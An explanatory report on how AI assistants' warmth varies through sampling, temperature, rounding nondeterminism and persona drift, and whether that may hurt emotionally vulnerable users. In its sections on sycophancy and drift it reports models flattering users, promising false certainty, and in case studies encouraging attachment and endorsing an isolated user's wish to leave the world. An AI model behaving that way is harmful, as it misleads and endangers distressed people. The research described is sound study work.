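# Variation in an AI assistant's warmth and the harm it may do to emotionally vulnerable users

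## What is the concern, and which users does it involve?

AI assistants such as ChatGPT (made by OpenAI) and Claude (made by Anthropic) are programs that answer written messages in ordinary language. People use them for code and spreadsheets, and also to talk about loneliness, arguments and bad nights. An assistant can answer the same message in different words and in a different tone, so a reply that is kind on one attempt may be curt on the next. It is not yet known whether this inconsistency hurts people who are already emotionally vulnerable. There is evidence for parts of this claim, but the full claim has not been demonstrated.

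Two replies to the same message can differ in warmth, as this invented example shows. Late in the evening, a user types, "My sister cancelled on me again. I think people are just tired of me." The assistant might reply, "I'm sorry, that sounds like a lonely evening. When it keeps happening it's easy to hear it as a verdict on you, and it may not be one. Do you want to ask her for another day, or just talk about tonight for a bit?" It might instead reply, "People cancel plans for many reasons. A cancellation does not necessarily mean that someone is tired of you. Consider asking your sister to suggest another date."

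The advice is nearly the same in both (invented) replies. Neither accepts that people are tired of the writer, and both suggest a new date. Someone checking for errors would pass either one. The worry is about what the second does to a person who was hoping for the first, and it breaks down into four links:

1. The assistant's replies differ in warmth from one occasion to another.
2. The user notices the difference.
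3. The user reads it as rejection, meaning that they believe the assistant has turned away from them.
4. That belief harms the user, for instance by deepening the distress or by putting them off asking anyone else for help.

Each link needs its own evidence. A researcher can send one message to a model a hundred times to show that its replies differ, but that experiment involves no users, so it cannot show whether anyone would notice. The probabilities of the links also multiply. If each of the four links held in half of the cases that reached it (a made-up figure), one occasion in sixteen would end in harm.

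A difference in warmth is harder to notice than the two replies above make it look, because the user normally sees only one of them. Transluce, an AI research organisation, recently simulated more than 50,000 conversations between AI models and invented users in crisis, partly because no two real users have the same conversation, which rules out a controlled comparison. Users have the same problem. Unless they ask the program to try again, they can compare a reply only with what they remember of earlier ones, or with what they hoped for.

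The concern here is that a change in the assistant's warmth does harm, beyond any harm from the coolness itself. A cool reply might also hurt someone who has never had a warm one, but that would be a problem with the assistant's general level of warmth, and an assistant whose warmth never varied could have it too.

### What warmth is

Warmth means how much care, attention and acceptance a reply conveys, as judged by readers or scored with a rubric. The word describes the text, whether or not the program feels anything.

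Agreement is different from warmth. If the assistant answered the message about the sister with "You're right, she obviously doesn't value you", it would be taking the writer's side, and it may well be wrong, since it knows only one side of one cancelled evening. Researchers call excessive agreement or praise sycophancy. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) measured it in roughly 38,000 conversations where people asked what they should do in their own lives. An automatic grader checked whether Claude pushed back, held its position under challenge, kept praise in proportion and spoke frankly. It found sycophantic behaviour in 9% of the conversations, and in 25% of those about relationships. None of the criteria concerns kindness, so a tender reply and a brusque one could both pass.

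Accuracy is separate again. Both replies about the sister are accurate, as far as anyone could tell from two sentences.

Warmth and sycophancy are distinct in concept, but it may be hard to train one without affecting the other. When OpenAI made ChatGPT friendlier in November 2025, a spokesperson told the news site Axios that people often conflate the two, and that the company can train and test them independently (*The risks of giving ChatGPT more personality*). OpenAI was describing its own product, and Anthropic's findings give some reason to think the separation is less clean in practice. Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations where the user pushed back, compared with 9% where the user did not, and the researchers suspect that training the model to be helpful and empathetic is part of the cause.

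### How a reply comes about

A chat model uses the conversation so far to assign a probability to each word or piece of a word that could come next. The software then picks one at random according to those probabilities, a step known as sampling, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the reply is complete. After the message about the sister, "I'm sorry" and "People cancel" might both be likely openings. Each later word depends on the words already chosen, so a brisk opening makes a brisk continuation more likely.

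The same pull operates across a whole conversation. Anthropic uses it in testing. Its researchers give a new model part of a conversation in which an older model was sycophantic, and present the older model's replies as the new model's own. This makes it harder for the new model to change direction, which the researchers compare to steering a ship that is already moving.

A session is one conversation, and the model itself retains nothing from one session to the next. It can draw on an earlier session only if the company's software has stored text and gives it to the model again. Many assistants have a general memory of this sort. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes a more specialised kind that ChatGPT also has, called "safety summaries". These are short factual notes about earlier signs of risk, which the system keeps for a limited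 time and uses only where there is a serious safety concern. OpenAI states that they do not serve as general personalisation or long-term memory. So a user who confides in an assistant one night may return the next evening to find that it has no record of the conversation, or that it has a brief note of the most alarming part.

The user probably feels they are returning to a persona, the character and manner that a model shows in conversation. Companies shape it through training and standing instructions, but the model has to produce it again each time, word by word.

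### Why a reply may turn cooler

Four different causes can produce the cool reply, and the user usually has no way to tell which one did.

Random sampling is the purest case, because a reply's warmth can vary even when the model, its settings and the message stay the same. Nobody chose the difference, and the user did nothing to cause it.

Persona drift is a gradual shift in an assistant's persona away from its intended form during a conversation. A user talking with the assistant over a long evening would experience a slow change, with no single reply where it happened.

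Refusals and safety messages come from rules that a company sets deliberately. OpenAI trains its models to give what it calls safe completions, which can mean a partial or high-level answer where detail might be unsafe. The company has also begun to re-route sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), so a user may be talking to a different model after a painful disclosure than before it. Unlike a randomly cool reply, which can come at any point, a safety response is triggered by signs of distress, so it tends to arrive just after the person has said the hardest thing. With safety summaries, the trigger may even lie in an earlier session. Such replies don't have to be cold, and OpenAI's own published examples are gentle, but the assistant's manner is liable to change when a safety response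 is triggered.

A model update is a deliberate change by the company to the model or its settings. It lasts and affects many people at once, so it is far easier to notice than chance variation in a single reply. After OpenAI withdrew its GPT-4o model in August 2025, complaints were so widespread that the company temporarily restored it (Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues, *She's Like a Person but Better*, 2025). Some updates directly affect users who are attached to the assistant. On a set of hard test conversations showing emotional reliance, OpenAI scored its October 2025 version of GPT-5 at 97% compliance with the behaviour it wanted, against 50% for the previous version. In one sample reply to a user who prefers talking to AIs over real people, the assistant thanks the user, then explains that it is there to add to what people give, not to replace them. The wording is warm, but a person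 who had grown very attached to the earlier version might still feel some distance in it.

Evidence about one of these causes does not necessarily apply to another. Grief over a withdrawn model is real evidence that people can feel abandoned by software, but only weak evidence that one curt paragraph makes them feel that way.

### Who is vulnerable

In this report, a vulnerable user is a person whose distress, isolation, age, mental illness or sensitivity to rejection makes a cool reply more likely to hurt. Vulnerability can be temporary, so someone with a good job and close friends may be vulnerable on the night of a bereavement but not a month later. In joint studies, researchers at OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab found that the effects of emotional use of ChatGPT varied with how people chose to use it and with their personal circumstances. This gives some support for looking at particular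 people instead of the average user.

Isolation matters because other people can correct a user's misreading of a reply. *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health*, a survey of US adolescents and young adults, found that 19.2% had used a chatbot for mental health advice and that 63.3% of those users had told nobody. If a user who has told nobody takes a flat reply personally, no friend or parent can point out that the program sometimes replies that way. Anthropic also found that people told Claude they had turned to AI because they could not reach or afford a professional.

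In the same survey, use was highest among those aged 18 to 21, at 24.1%. Of those who had sought such advice, 91.7% rated it somewhat or very helpful, which is the best evidence against the concern. People who found the advice helpful overall may still have had some bad experiences, but the figure does not suggest that young people commonly come away feeling rejected.

*Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* brings together earlier surveys. Among people with a past or present mental health condition, 38% in a Dutch sample and 49% in an American one had talked to an AI about their psychological troubles. Figures for general adult samples range from 24% to 47%. Because the two ranges overlap and the surveys asked different questions, they do not prove that use is concentrated among people with mental illness. *Current Real-World Use of Large Language Models for Mental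 Health* provides stronger evidence because it compares people within one sample. The 24% of surveyed US adults who used the models for mental health had poorer mental health and quality of life than those who did not.

Rejection sensitivity, a tendency to expect rejection and readily see it, is the trait closest to the concern because it directly affects how a person reads an ambiguous reply. Users' reasons for talking to an AI may matter too. Manoli and colleagues surveyed 204 heavy users of ChatGPT and of Replika, an app that sells AI companionship, and interviewed 30. They found that part of the appeal was qualities no human has, including constant availability and "inexhaustible tolerance". It seems plausible that someone who values such tolerance would be especially alert to a reply that sounds impatient.

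### How many people

The most widely quoted numbers are OpenAI's estimates from October 2025. The head counts below multiply OpenAI's estimated shares by the number of users. The first set uses the 800 million weekly users of that time, which is also the base for the figures in Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis*. The second uses one billion, a number ChatGPT had passed by September 2026 according to OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026), and assumes that the shares have not changed, which is uncertain.

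| Signs in a given week | Share of users | Share of messages | People, of 800 million | People, of 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 | 700,000 |
| Potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million | 1.5 million |
| Explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05%* | 1.2 million | 1.5 million |

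*The message figure also takes in implicit indicators and suicidal thoughts.

The categories overlap, so adding them up overstates the total. Together they cover between 0.15% and 0.37% of weekly users, or 1.5 to 3.7 million people for every billion users. OpenAI calls its figures initial estimates that may change materially. It also acknowledges that detecting something so rare means accepting some false alarms to catch a useful share of real cases.

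A larger difficulty is that these figures count danger signs in messages. The person whose sister cancelled would probably appear in none of the three rows, even though the concern is about users like that. Newer work shows that estimates also depend heavily on what is counted. McBain, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Prevalence of Mental Health Discussions in Publicly Available Generative AI Conversations*, ran an automatic classifier over 620,699 ChatGPT conversations from a public collection. It classified 0.21% of them as a real, identifiable person explicitly seeking help for a psychological problem, and 4.90%, about 23 times as many, as having any mental health content. In a hand-checked sample, about a third of the conversations it flagged were false alarms, and people whose chats go into a public collection may confide less than others do.

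Other estimates of how often people discuss ordinary personal matters are roughly similar to the wider figure. Anthropic found that roughly 6% of Claude conversations were requests for personal guidance, and Axios cites a Washington Post analysis in which around 10% of ChatGPT chats seemed to be about emotions. Most of these users are presumably not highly vulnerable. The group relevant to concerns about tone is probably larger than the fraction of a percent in evident danger and smaller than these broader groups, but no published figure establishes its size.

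## Why does the same message get different replies?

A model chooses each word in a reply by a random draw, called sampling. A simple hand calculation can roughly estimate how often it could give a cool reply even when a warm one is more likely.

### Scores, probabilities and temperature

At each step, the model scores every word in a fixed vocabulary, and a higher score makes a word more likely to be chosen. The vocabulary usually has tens or hundreds of thousands of entries, according to *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial on why AI systems can respond differently to the same input.

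A formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

P(word i) = exp(sᵢ / T) ÷ [exp(s₁ / T) + exp(s₂ / T) + … + exp(sₙ / T)]

In the formula, sᵢ is the score of word i, n is the number of words in the vocabulary, exp is the exponential function and T is the temperature. The exponential makes every value positive, and dividing each value by the total makes them add up to one. A low temperature widens the gaps between the scores, so the highest-scoring word gets nearly all of the probability. Raising the temperature narrows the gaps and makes the other words more likely.

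Suppose the reply to the message about the sister who cancelled can begin only with a warm opening ("I'm sorry") or a practical one ("People cancel"), and that these score 2.0 and 0.5. At temperature 1, exp(2.0) is 7.39 and exp(0.5) is 1.65, so the practical opening has a probability of 1.65 ÷ (7.39 + 1.65), or about 18%. At temperature 0.5, dividing the scores by the temperature doubles them to 4.0 and 1.0. Their exponentials are 54.6 and 2.72, so the practical opening's probability falls to about 5%.

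The software then generates an effectively random number between 0 and 1. At temperature 1, a number below 0.82 produces the warm opening, and a higher one produces the practical opening.

| Temperature | Chance of the practical opening in one reply | Chance of at least one practical opening in ten replies |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.7% | 6% |
| 0.5 | 5% | 38% |
| 1 | 18% | 87% |
| 2 | 32% | 98% |

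The last column assumes ten separate replies, each with the same two scores. Real scores would change from message to message, but someone who often confides in an assistant will probably still get a reply that isn't warm at some point, even if warm replies are clearly more likely.

Only the gap between the scores matters, so scores of 12.0 and 10.5 would give the same result. If the gap were zero, the two openings would be equally likely at any temperature above 0. If the practical opening had the higher score, lowering the temperature would make the cool reply more common. Temperature therefore controls how strongly the choice favors the higher-scoring opening, while the scores come from the model's training and the text it is given.

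The software could always take the highest-scoring word instead of drawing one at random, a method engineers call greedy decoding. Hydari and Iqbal point out that this can make text repetitive, which is one reason to draw at random.

### Cutting off unlikely words

Thousands of words that would make no sense next each keep a tiny probability, and over a long reply one of them might well be picked. Top-p sampling, also called nucleus sampling, prevents most of this. The software ranks the words from most to least likely and keeps the shortest list from the top whose probabilities add up to at least p. It then rescales those probabilities to add up to one and uses them to pick a word at random. A simpler method, top-k sampling, keeps a fixed number of the most likely words.

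Top-p either leaves the practical opening's probability unchanged or removes that opening entirely. At temperature 1 with p set to 0.9, the warm opening's 82% falls short of the threshold, so the practical opening keeps its 18%. With p set to 0.8, the warm opening reaches the threshold alone, so the practical one can never occur. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises the warm opening to 95%, which is enough to exclude the practical one even with p at 0.9.

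In general, though, top-p does little to prevent curt replies. It is meant to filter out nonsense by removing words to which the model assigns a low probability, but a curt reply is usually fluent, sensible English. For example, top-p would normally allow "People cancel plans for many reasons."

### Why the opening words matter most

The model scores its whole vocabulary again after drawing each word, so the first word affects the odds of every later one. Hydari and Iqbal calculate that a vocabulary of 50,000 words allows about 9.5 × 10⁹³ different 20-word sequences.

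The warmth of a reply could depend heavily on its opening. Suppose also that 95% of replies with the warm opening are warm overall, but only 30% of those with the practical opening are. At temperature 1, about 17% of all replies would then be cool. Three quarters of the cool replies would have the practical opening, although fewer than one in five of all replies start that way.

The strength of this effect in a real model depends on how readily the model recovers. For example, "People cancel plans for many reasons, and it still hurts when it's your sister" starts practical and ends kind. Hydari and Iqbal make a similar point about ordinary chat, where a different draw may only change the wording. They worry more about agents, programs that act on the text they generate, because a few different words can change where an agent sends a customer's refund request. So it is easy to show that an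 assistant's words vary, but researchers have to test whether its warmth varies by measuring it in emotional conversations.

Many current models also generate reasoning before they answer, and the user may see none of it. Hydari and Iqbal note that this reasoning is generated word by word, just as the reply is. Two runs could therefore differ well before the first visible word. The reasoning might treat the message about the sister as a request for comfort in one run and as a request for advice in the other. The two runs would then begin the reply with different scores for "I'm sorry" and "People cancel".

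To isolate the effect of sampling, a test must keep the entire input fixed, including the standing instructions, the earlier conversation and any stored memory, because changing any of these also changes the scores.

### Why temperature 0 does not guarantee identical replies

Setting the temperature to 0 should make the same input give the same output every time. The softmax formula would divide by zero at that setting, so software usually uses greedy decoding instead, which involves no random draw.

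Replies to the same message can vary even when the temperature, the setting that controls randomness, is 0.0, according to Anthropic's *Method*, a reference page for programmers. Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters* describes a related setting called the seed, a number that fixes the sequence of random draws. A developer who reuses a seed should get the same reply again, but Google promises only a "best effort".

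The best-known explanation, and a test supporting it, come from *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab published in September 2025. They gave a large open model, Qwen3-235B, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0, generating 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) each time. They got 80 different replies, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All the replies were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and the other 8 as "New York City".

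The cause is rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. If a program adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it gets 0, because rounding removes the 0.1. If it does the subtraction first, it gets 0.1. A model computes its scores using vast numbers of such additions.

A server handles many users' requests together in a batch, and the order in which it adds numbers can depend on the size of the batch. The same message can therefore produce slightly different scores for the possible next words when the server is busy than when it is quiet. The highest-scoring word usually stays the same, but when two words are almost tied, the difference can swap them, and the rest of the reply then builds on a different word.

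He and colleagues reject a common explanation, that the variation comes from the unpredictable timing of parallel processors. They repeated one large matrix multiplication, the basic operation in these models, 1,000 times on the same data and got exactly the same result each time. In their account, the server always gives the same results for the same set of requests, but a user still can't predict the reply because it depends partly on how many other people are using the service at that moment. When they rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected the order of addition, all 1,000 replies were identical. Software for running models has begun to adopt this approach, though not universally, according to *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026). *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (November 2026) still treats batch effects at temperature 0 as a current problem.

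Rounding is probably a minor cause of changes in warmth. In the example of the two openings, the gap of 1.5 between the scores is far too wide for an ordinary rounding error to close, so at temperature 0 the reply would open warmly every time. Rounding can change the choice only when the scores are nearly tied, which seems to be uncommon. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) found that differences were sparse and clustered at a few positions in the text across thousands of completions requested from OpenAI's models with fixed seeds. The 80 texts about Feynman show a change in wording, not necessarily in tone. Even the first split, between Queens and New York City, didn't change the facts, because Queens is part of the city.

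### Models that accept no temperature setting

Developers who build on the newest models often can't set the temperature. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells them to remove temperature and top-p from their requests unless they have switched off the model's reasoning, which they can't do on GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* also tells developers to leave out temperature, top-p and top-k, and some values produce an error. On Anthropic models that do accept a temperature setting, it ranges from 0 to 1 and defaults to 1.

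The companies presumably still sample, at settings they choose. Outside researchers can send such a model the same message many times and see how much the replies vary, but only the companies can test whether a lower temperature would make the replies steadier.

### How often chance changes a refusal

Chance can affect both the wording of a model's reply and whether the model helps at all. An assistant may answer a request on one attempt and decline it on the next, a change that almost any user would notice. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026) measured how often this happens.

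Larsen gave 876 harmful prompts to four fairly small models, with 7 to 12 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The prompts came from AdvBench and HarmBench, two standard collections for testing whether models refuse dangerous requests. Each model answered each prompt 20 times, once for every combination of four temperatures (0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1) and five seeds, giving 70,080 replies. An LLM judge, a language model that assesses replies against a rubric, labelled each reply as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. Claude 3.5 Haiku was the judge for the comparison between models.

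To express how steady a model is on one prompt, Larsen defines a Safety Stability Index:

index = number of replies with the most common label ÷ total number of replies

In 20 replies to one request for a copyrighted passage, the assistant refused 10 times, answered partially 7 times and complied 3 times. Refusal was the most common label, so the index was 10 ÷ 20, or 0.50. The index is 1 if all 20 replies have the same label and about a third if they split evenly among the three labels. Larsen counts a prompt as unstable when its index is below 0.8, but calls this threshold somewhat arbitrary.

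| Model | Prompts whose label changed, 20 runs | Mean index | Unstable prompts | Label changed, 5 runs at temperature 0 | Label changed, 5 runs at temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 18.4% | 0.965 | 6.7% | 4.9% | 12.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 26.3% | 0.938 | 12.0% | 9.2% | 22.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27.3% | 0.944 | 10.4% | 5.1% | 23.6% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 27.7% | 0.938 | 11.8% | 12.0% | 18.4% |

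Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of prompts got more than one label across 20 runs. These figures make the variation sound larger than it is, since one odd reply out of 20 is enough for a prompt to count, and the runs mix four temperatures that no single user would experience together. The last column is closer to ordinary use. It shows that between 13% and 24% of prompts got more than one label in only five runs at temperature 1. The mean index was still above 0.93 for every model, so most prompts nearly always got the same label and a minority accounted for most of the variation.

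Many of the changes were also fairly mild. If partial answers count as refusals, the average share of prompts that changed falls from 24.9% to 11.4%, so more than half of the changing prompts only moved between a refusal and a hedged, partial answer.

Some of the instability comes from the judge. Labels changed on 27.3% of prompts when Claude judged Llama 3.1 8B's replies, and on 32% when Llama 3.1 70B judged the same replies. Across two of the models, the judges gave the same label to 89.1% of replies. When Larsen kept only those replies, the share of prompts with label changes fell from 26.8% to 17.5%. That correction may be too strict, since judges would be expected to disagree on borderline replies.

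In the runs at temperature 0, Llama 3.1 8B produced five identical replies for 73.4% of prompts, and Qwen 2.5 7B for only 17.6%, which fits what Thinking Machines Lab found about rounding. The judge still gave mixed labels to 9 of the 154 Qwen prompts with five identical replies, so the model cannot have caused those differences in labels. Anyone who uses an LLM judge to measure variation in warmth will face the same problem, and probably a worse one, because warmth is harder to label than a refusal.

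Instability also depended heavily on the subject. The 112 prompts about copyrighted material had a mean index of 0.568, and 89.3% of them were unstable. For hacking the mean was 0.862. The 15 prompts about self-harm were the steadiest group, with a mean of 0.990 and no unstable prompts. Larsen attributes this to safety training, which gives clear guidance on self-harm, whereas it is less obvious whether reproducing a copyrighted text does harm. This is plausible, but the paper doesn't test it. Larsen also sorted the prompts into subjects afterwards by searching for keywords, and 15 prompts is a very small group.

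The self-harm result is mildly reassuring, but we can infer little from it about how a distressed person would fare. The prompts come from lists of harmful requests, and asking a model for dangerous material is different from telling it you can't face tomorrow. The models are also much smaller than the ones behind leading assistants, and Larsen leaves open whether larger models' replies vary as much.

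The labels record only the model's decision, not its tone. Twenty refusals of the same request would score a perfect 1.0 even if ten were gentle and ten were curt, so a model could have an excellent index and still vary widely in warmth. The label can also change while the tone stays the same, since a model can be kind or brusque whether it declines or complies. Studies of users would be needed to learn how a refusal feels to the person who receives it.

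In an exploratory analysis, prompts with obvious danger words such as "bomb" or "kill" were slightly more stable than others, and prompts of several sentences were slightly less stable. Both correlations were weak (0.18 and −0.21). If tone followed a similar pattern, it would vary most by chance in replies to long, ambiguous messages, which people often write when they are upset. But tone may well not follow that pattern. A message about a cancelled evening gives a model no reason to refuse, so it would probably help almost every time, though how kindly it does so could still vary.

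## Why does an assistant's manner shift during long conversations and between sessions?

Besides varying by chance from one reply to the next, an assistant's manner may shift in a consistent direction as a conversation grows longer. This is persona drift, and repeated runs can separate it from chance. If a judge scores the warmth of every reply, then in any one run:

score at turn t = typical score at turn t + chance deviation

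Chance deviations are positive in some runs and negative in others, so averaging mostly cancels them. With 100 runs, the error in the average is about a tenth of the spread between single runs. If the average still rises or falls from turn to turn, the cause is drift.

A long conversation can go quite differently if it is run again, but a user sees only one run. *FIGS* (2026), a benchmark for sycophancy in long conversations, compared pairs of runs of the same scenario. The assistant behaved differently in 28–29% of pairs for a Gemini and a GLM model, and in 37% for a DeepSeek model. The simulated user often responded differently too, so the assistant's sampling doesn't explain all of the variation.

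### Early evidence

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) made an early measurement of drift in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*. They gave each of two copies of a chatbot its own system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places before a conversation, and had the copies talk to each other for eight rounds. One prompt might require replies in French and the other a joyful tone. The researchers then went back to each round, swapped in a test question and ran a short program to check whether the answer still followed the instruction. Across 200 conversations, LLaMA-2-chat-70B gradually stopped following its own system prompt and began to follow its partner's.

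Li and colleagues propose an explanation based on attention, the weight a model gives each earlier word when it produces the next one. In a smaller LLaMA-2 model, the share of attention on the system prompt held roughly steady within a reply but dropped sharply from one turn to the next. They call their explanation a hypothesis because they had shown only that the two declines occur together.

LLaMA-2 is now very old, and obeying an instruction is different from being warm. Still, if a company asks for a kind manner in its system prompt, the request may have less effect as the conversation adds more text, including messages in the user's own tone.

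### The Assistant Axis

An assistant's manner also comes from training, and that part can drift with no system prompt involved. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) tracked it in three open models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) using activations, the long lists of numbers that a model computes as it processes each word.

The researchers first had each model play 275 characters, from consultants and reviewers to ghosts and hermits. Five system prompts and 240 questions gave 1,200 replies per character. An LLM judge filtered out replies that didn't play the part, and the researchers averaged the activations over the rest. They did the same for 1,200 replies in which the model answered as itself. The axis is the difference between the two kinds of average:

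Assistant Axis = average for the default assistant − average across the role-played characters

A separate analysis of how the characters differ most from one another produced a similar direction, which suggests the axis isn't just a product of this subtraction. Traits such as "transparent" and "grounded" lie towards the assistant's end, and "enigmatic" and "dramatic" lie towards the other.

To place a reply on the axis, the researchers average its activations and project them onto it, which means multiplying matching numbers and adding up the products:

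position = h₁v₁ + h₂v₂ + … + hₙvₙ

Here h is the reply's average activations, v is the axis and n is how many numbers each contains, which is thousands in real models. If n were 2 and the axis were (0.8, 0.6), a reply with activations (3, 1) would be at 3.0 and one with (1, 1) would be at 1.4, further from the default assistant. Repeating this calculation at every turn shows how the replies move along the axis during the conversation.

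Three stronger models played the users, in 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each of four subjects. On average, the tested models stayed near their default in coding and writing but moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about AI. The pattern held for all three tested models and all three simulated users. Averaging conversations on different topics cancels chance much as averaging reruns of one script would, so sampling is a poor explanation for the pattern.

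The user's latest message seems to matter most. Lu and colleagues used numerical summaries of each message's meaning to predict where the next reply would fall. The summaries explained between 53% and 77% of the variation in position, depending on the model, but only about 10% of the variation in how far a reply had moved from the previous one. Requests for a checklist, an edit or a technical explanation kept the model near its default. Emotional disclosures and demands that the model describe its inner experience moved it away. Coding conversations consist mostly of bounded requests, which bring the model back, while therapy-like conversations may contain hardly any.

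In these results, the model's manner seems to follow the content of the conversation rather than wear down slowly, so "drift" is a slightly misleading word. However, the user's messages also depend on what the model has already written. The shift can also reverse. In one test, Qwen had taken on the role of a broker in insider trading, and a series of ordinary how-to questions brought it back to its default range. Someone who confides in an assistant for an hour and then asks for help with a spreadsheet might find that its manner changes almost at once.

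How quickly an assistant's manner shifts may depend on the model. In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) identified internal signals of an immersive mode that two small models use for role-play and stories. Strong emotion from a user sometimes triggered this mode in ordinary assistant replies, which then became theatrical. Gemma 3 4B entered the mode immediately, while Llama 3.1 8B entered it gradually over several turns.

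### Sessions of hundreds of turns

Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *CONTEXTECHO*, studied much longer sessions, but their setting is coding. Their main test used a real session of 1,242 turns. At 12 points they copied the conversation so far, asked the copy an unrelated question such as which programming language it liked best, and threw the copy away, so that the question couldn't affect the session. An LLM judge scored the answer from 0 (drifted) to 3 (fully assistant-like). For comparison, they asked the same question after meaningless filler text of the same length:

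drift gap = average score after filler − average score after the real session

One model disclaimed having any preference after filler, scoring 3, but chose Python after the real session, scoring 0. The gap between the two conditions was at least 0.30 for 17 of the 23 models tested, and it varied widely even among models from the same company. In an extension from September 2026, Claude Opus 5 had a gap of 1.20 and GPT-6 had almost none.

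When a session outgrows the text a model can take in, the software replaces the older part with a summary, a step called compaction. Compaction did little to restore the assistant's original manner. Across 57 sessions and 169 compactions, the gap changed by −0.03 on average, within the 0.08 margin the researchers had chosen beforehand as negligible. The drift was already there by the first checkpoint, a tenth of the way in, and then declined slightly.

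The size of the effect is much less certain than its pattern. Five judges from different model families scored the 57 sessions and disagreed even about whether the average gap was positive, though they agreed better on which models drifted more. In the main test, every model also received a transcript from a Claude session, so most of them were continuing another model's conversation.

Ding and colleagues found drift in coding sessions, whereas Lu and colleagues found stability. The two results may be compatible, since Lu and colleagues measured replies to coding requests and Ding and colleagues asked a personal question after the coding. If the latest message matters most, an assistant could stay steady while the user keeps to the task and show a changed manner once the subject turns personal. Nobody has tested this directly, and the two studies also used different models.

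Evidence from real users suggests that the shift starts later. *Voice-Based Conversational Agents as AI Care Assistants* (2026) reports drift, meaning that the assistant left its task or overstepped its role, in 160 of 449 sessions with older adults. In five of six session types, drift was rare at the start and most common in the later middle. In sessions on physical wellness, it rose from 3% of the assistant's turns in the first tenth of the session to a peak of 38%, but in those on social wellness it never passed 11%. A reply can drift in this sense whether its tone is kind or unkind.

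### Where conversations settle

*Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) found that each model tends to drift toward its own characteristic content and style. Ko and Geiping had pairs of models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns, and converted each reply into a list of numbers that reflects its content and style. When two copies of one model debated, the conversations began in a region shared across models and then moved toward a separate region for each model. The distance from a model's final replies to those of the nearest other model ranged from 1.5 times the spread among its own final replies, for Nemotron, to 4.1 times, for Gemini Flash.

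When some of the debates were repeated with three random seeds, the runs ended in comparable regions. Averaging over runs would not remove a shift like this, because the runs share it.

An assistant's conversation partner also affects how its manner shifts. When two different models debated, each usually ended up partway towards the other's region. On a scale where 0 means no movement and 1 means arriving at the partner's endpoint, Claude Haiku moved 0.27 on average and GPT-4.1 nano 0.67. A human user may influence an assistant in a similar way, and some assistants more than others, but Ko and Geiping did not test conversations with humans.

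Ko and Geiping's judge scored traits such as agreement and flattery, not warmth, but they also describe a related case in which the emotional tone did change. In over 90% of conversations between copies of Claude Opus 4, Anthropic saw philosophical exploration give way to mutual gratitude and then to symbols with almost no words. One possible explanation they mention is that each copy returns a slightly stronger version of the other's positive tendencies. A distressed person would presumably return those tendencies less reliably.

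### Do replies get warmer or cooler?

The Assistant Axis does not measure warmth. For Llama, "patient" and "supportive" are among the traits closest to the default, so moving away from the default could in principle make it colder. In the published case studies, however, the replies became more intimate, and readers might well score them as warm even though they were dangerous. Llama began by telling a simulated user who was growing attached to it, "My primary goal is to provide assistance", and later wrote, "I've never interacted with anyone like you before". Qwen told an increasingly isolated user, "I will be with you forever". Llama went on to endorse its user's wish to leave the world behind. Holding the activations within their normal range prevented that reply.

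*Beyond Small Talk* (Kwok, Ning and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence on direction because it varied how much a simulated user had disclosed earlier while keeping the current message the same. The model's behaviour differed in 119 of 832 comparisons (14%), so earlier conversation has some influence beyond the latest message. Long exposure to deep disclosures seemed to matter more than their order or the single deepest one. After a deep episode, 38 measures of behaviour differed from those in a conversation that had stayed shallow. Four shallow turns later, 30 still differed, but the typical difference had faded to 58% of its original size.

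In one example from Kwok and colleagues, a user mentioned a tight budget to GPT-4.1 before disclosing anything painful, and got a cheerful "Smart move!" When the budget came up again after a painful disclosure, the reply began "It's tough when you're working hard" and offered encouragement. The researchers say they don't know whether users would find this attentive or unnecessary.

Two other studies also suggest a shift towards warmth, but both have weaknesses. In *The Slow Drift of Support*, Cheng, Kang and colleagues (2026) had 50 simulated patients press three models for reassurance over as many as 20 turns. The models often gave in, most commonly by promising that everything would certainly be fine. They first did so after an average of 9.2 turns when the patients followed a fixed script, and 4.6 when the patients adapted to the replies. But the patients were escalating on purpose, and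 a model with the same small chance of giving in at every turn would also last several turns, so the averages alone do not show a gradual shift. In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), users of AI companions recalled that the companions had escalated the relationship and become better at validating them. This evidence relies on users' memories, and the products were designed for closeness.

Warmth in one turn may also lead to more warmth in later turns. *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2025) found that human-like behaviour in one turn, including relationship-building, made such behaviour more likely in the next.

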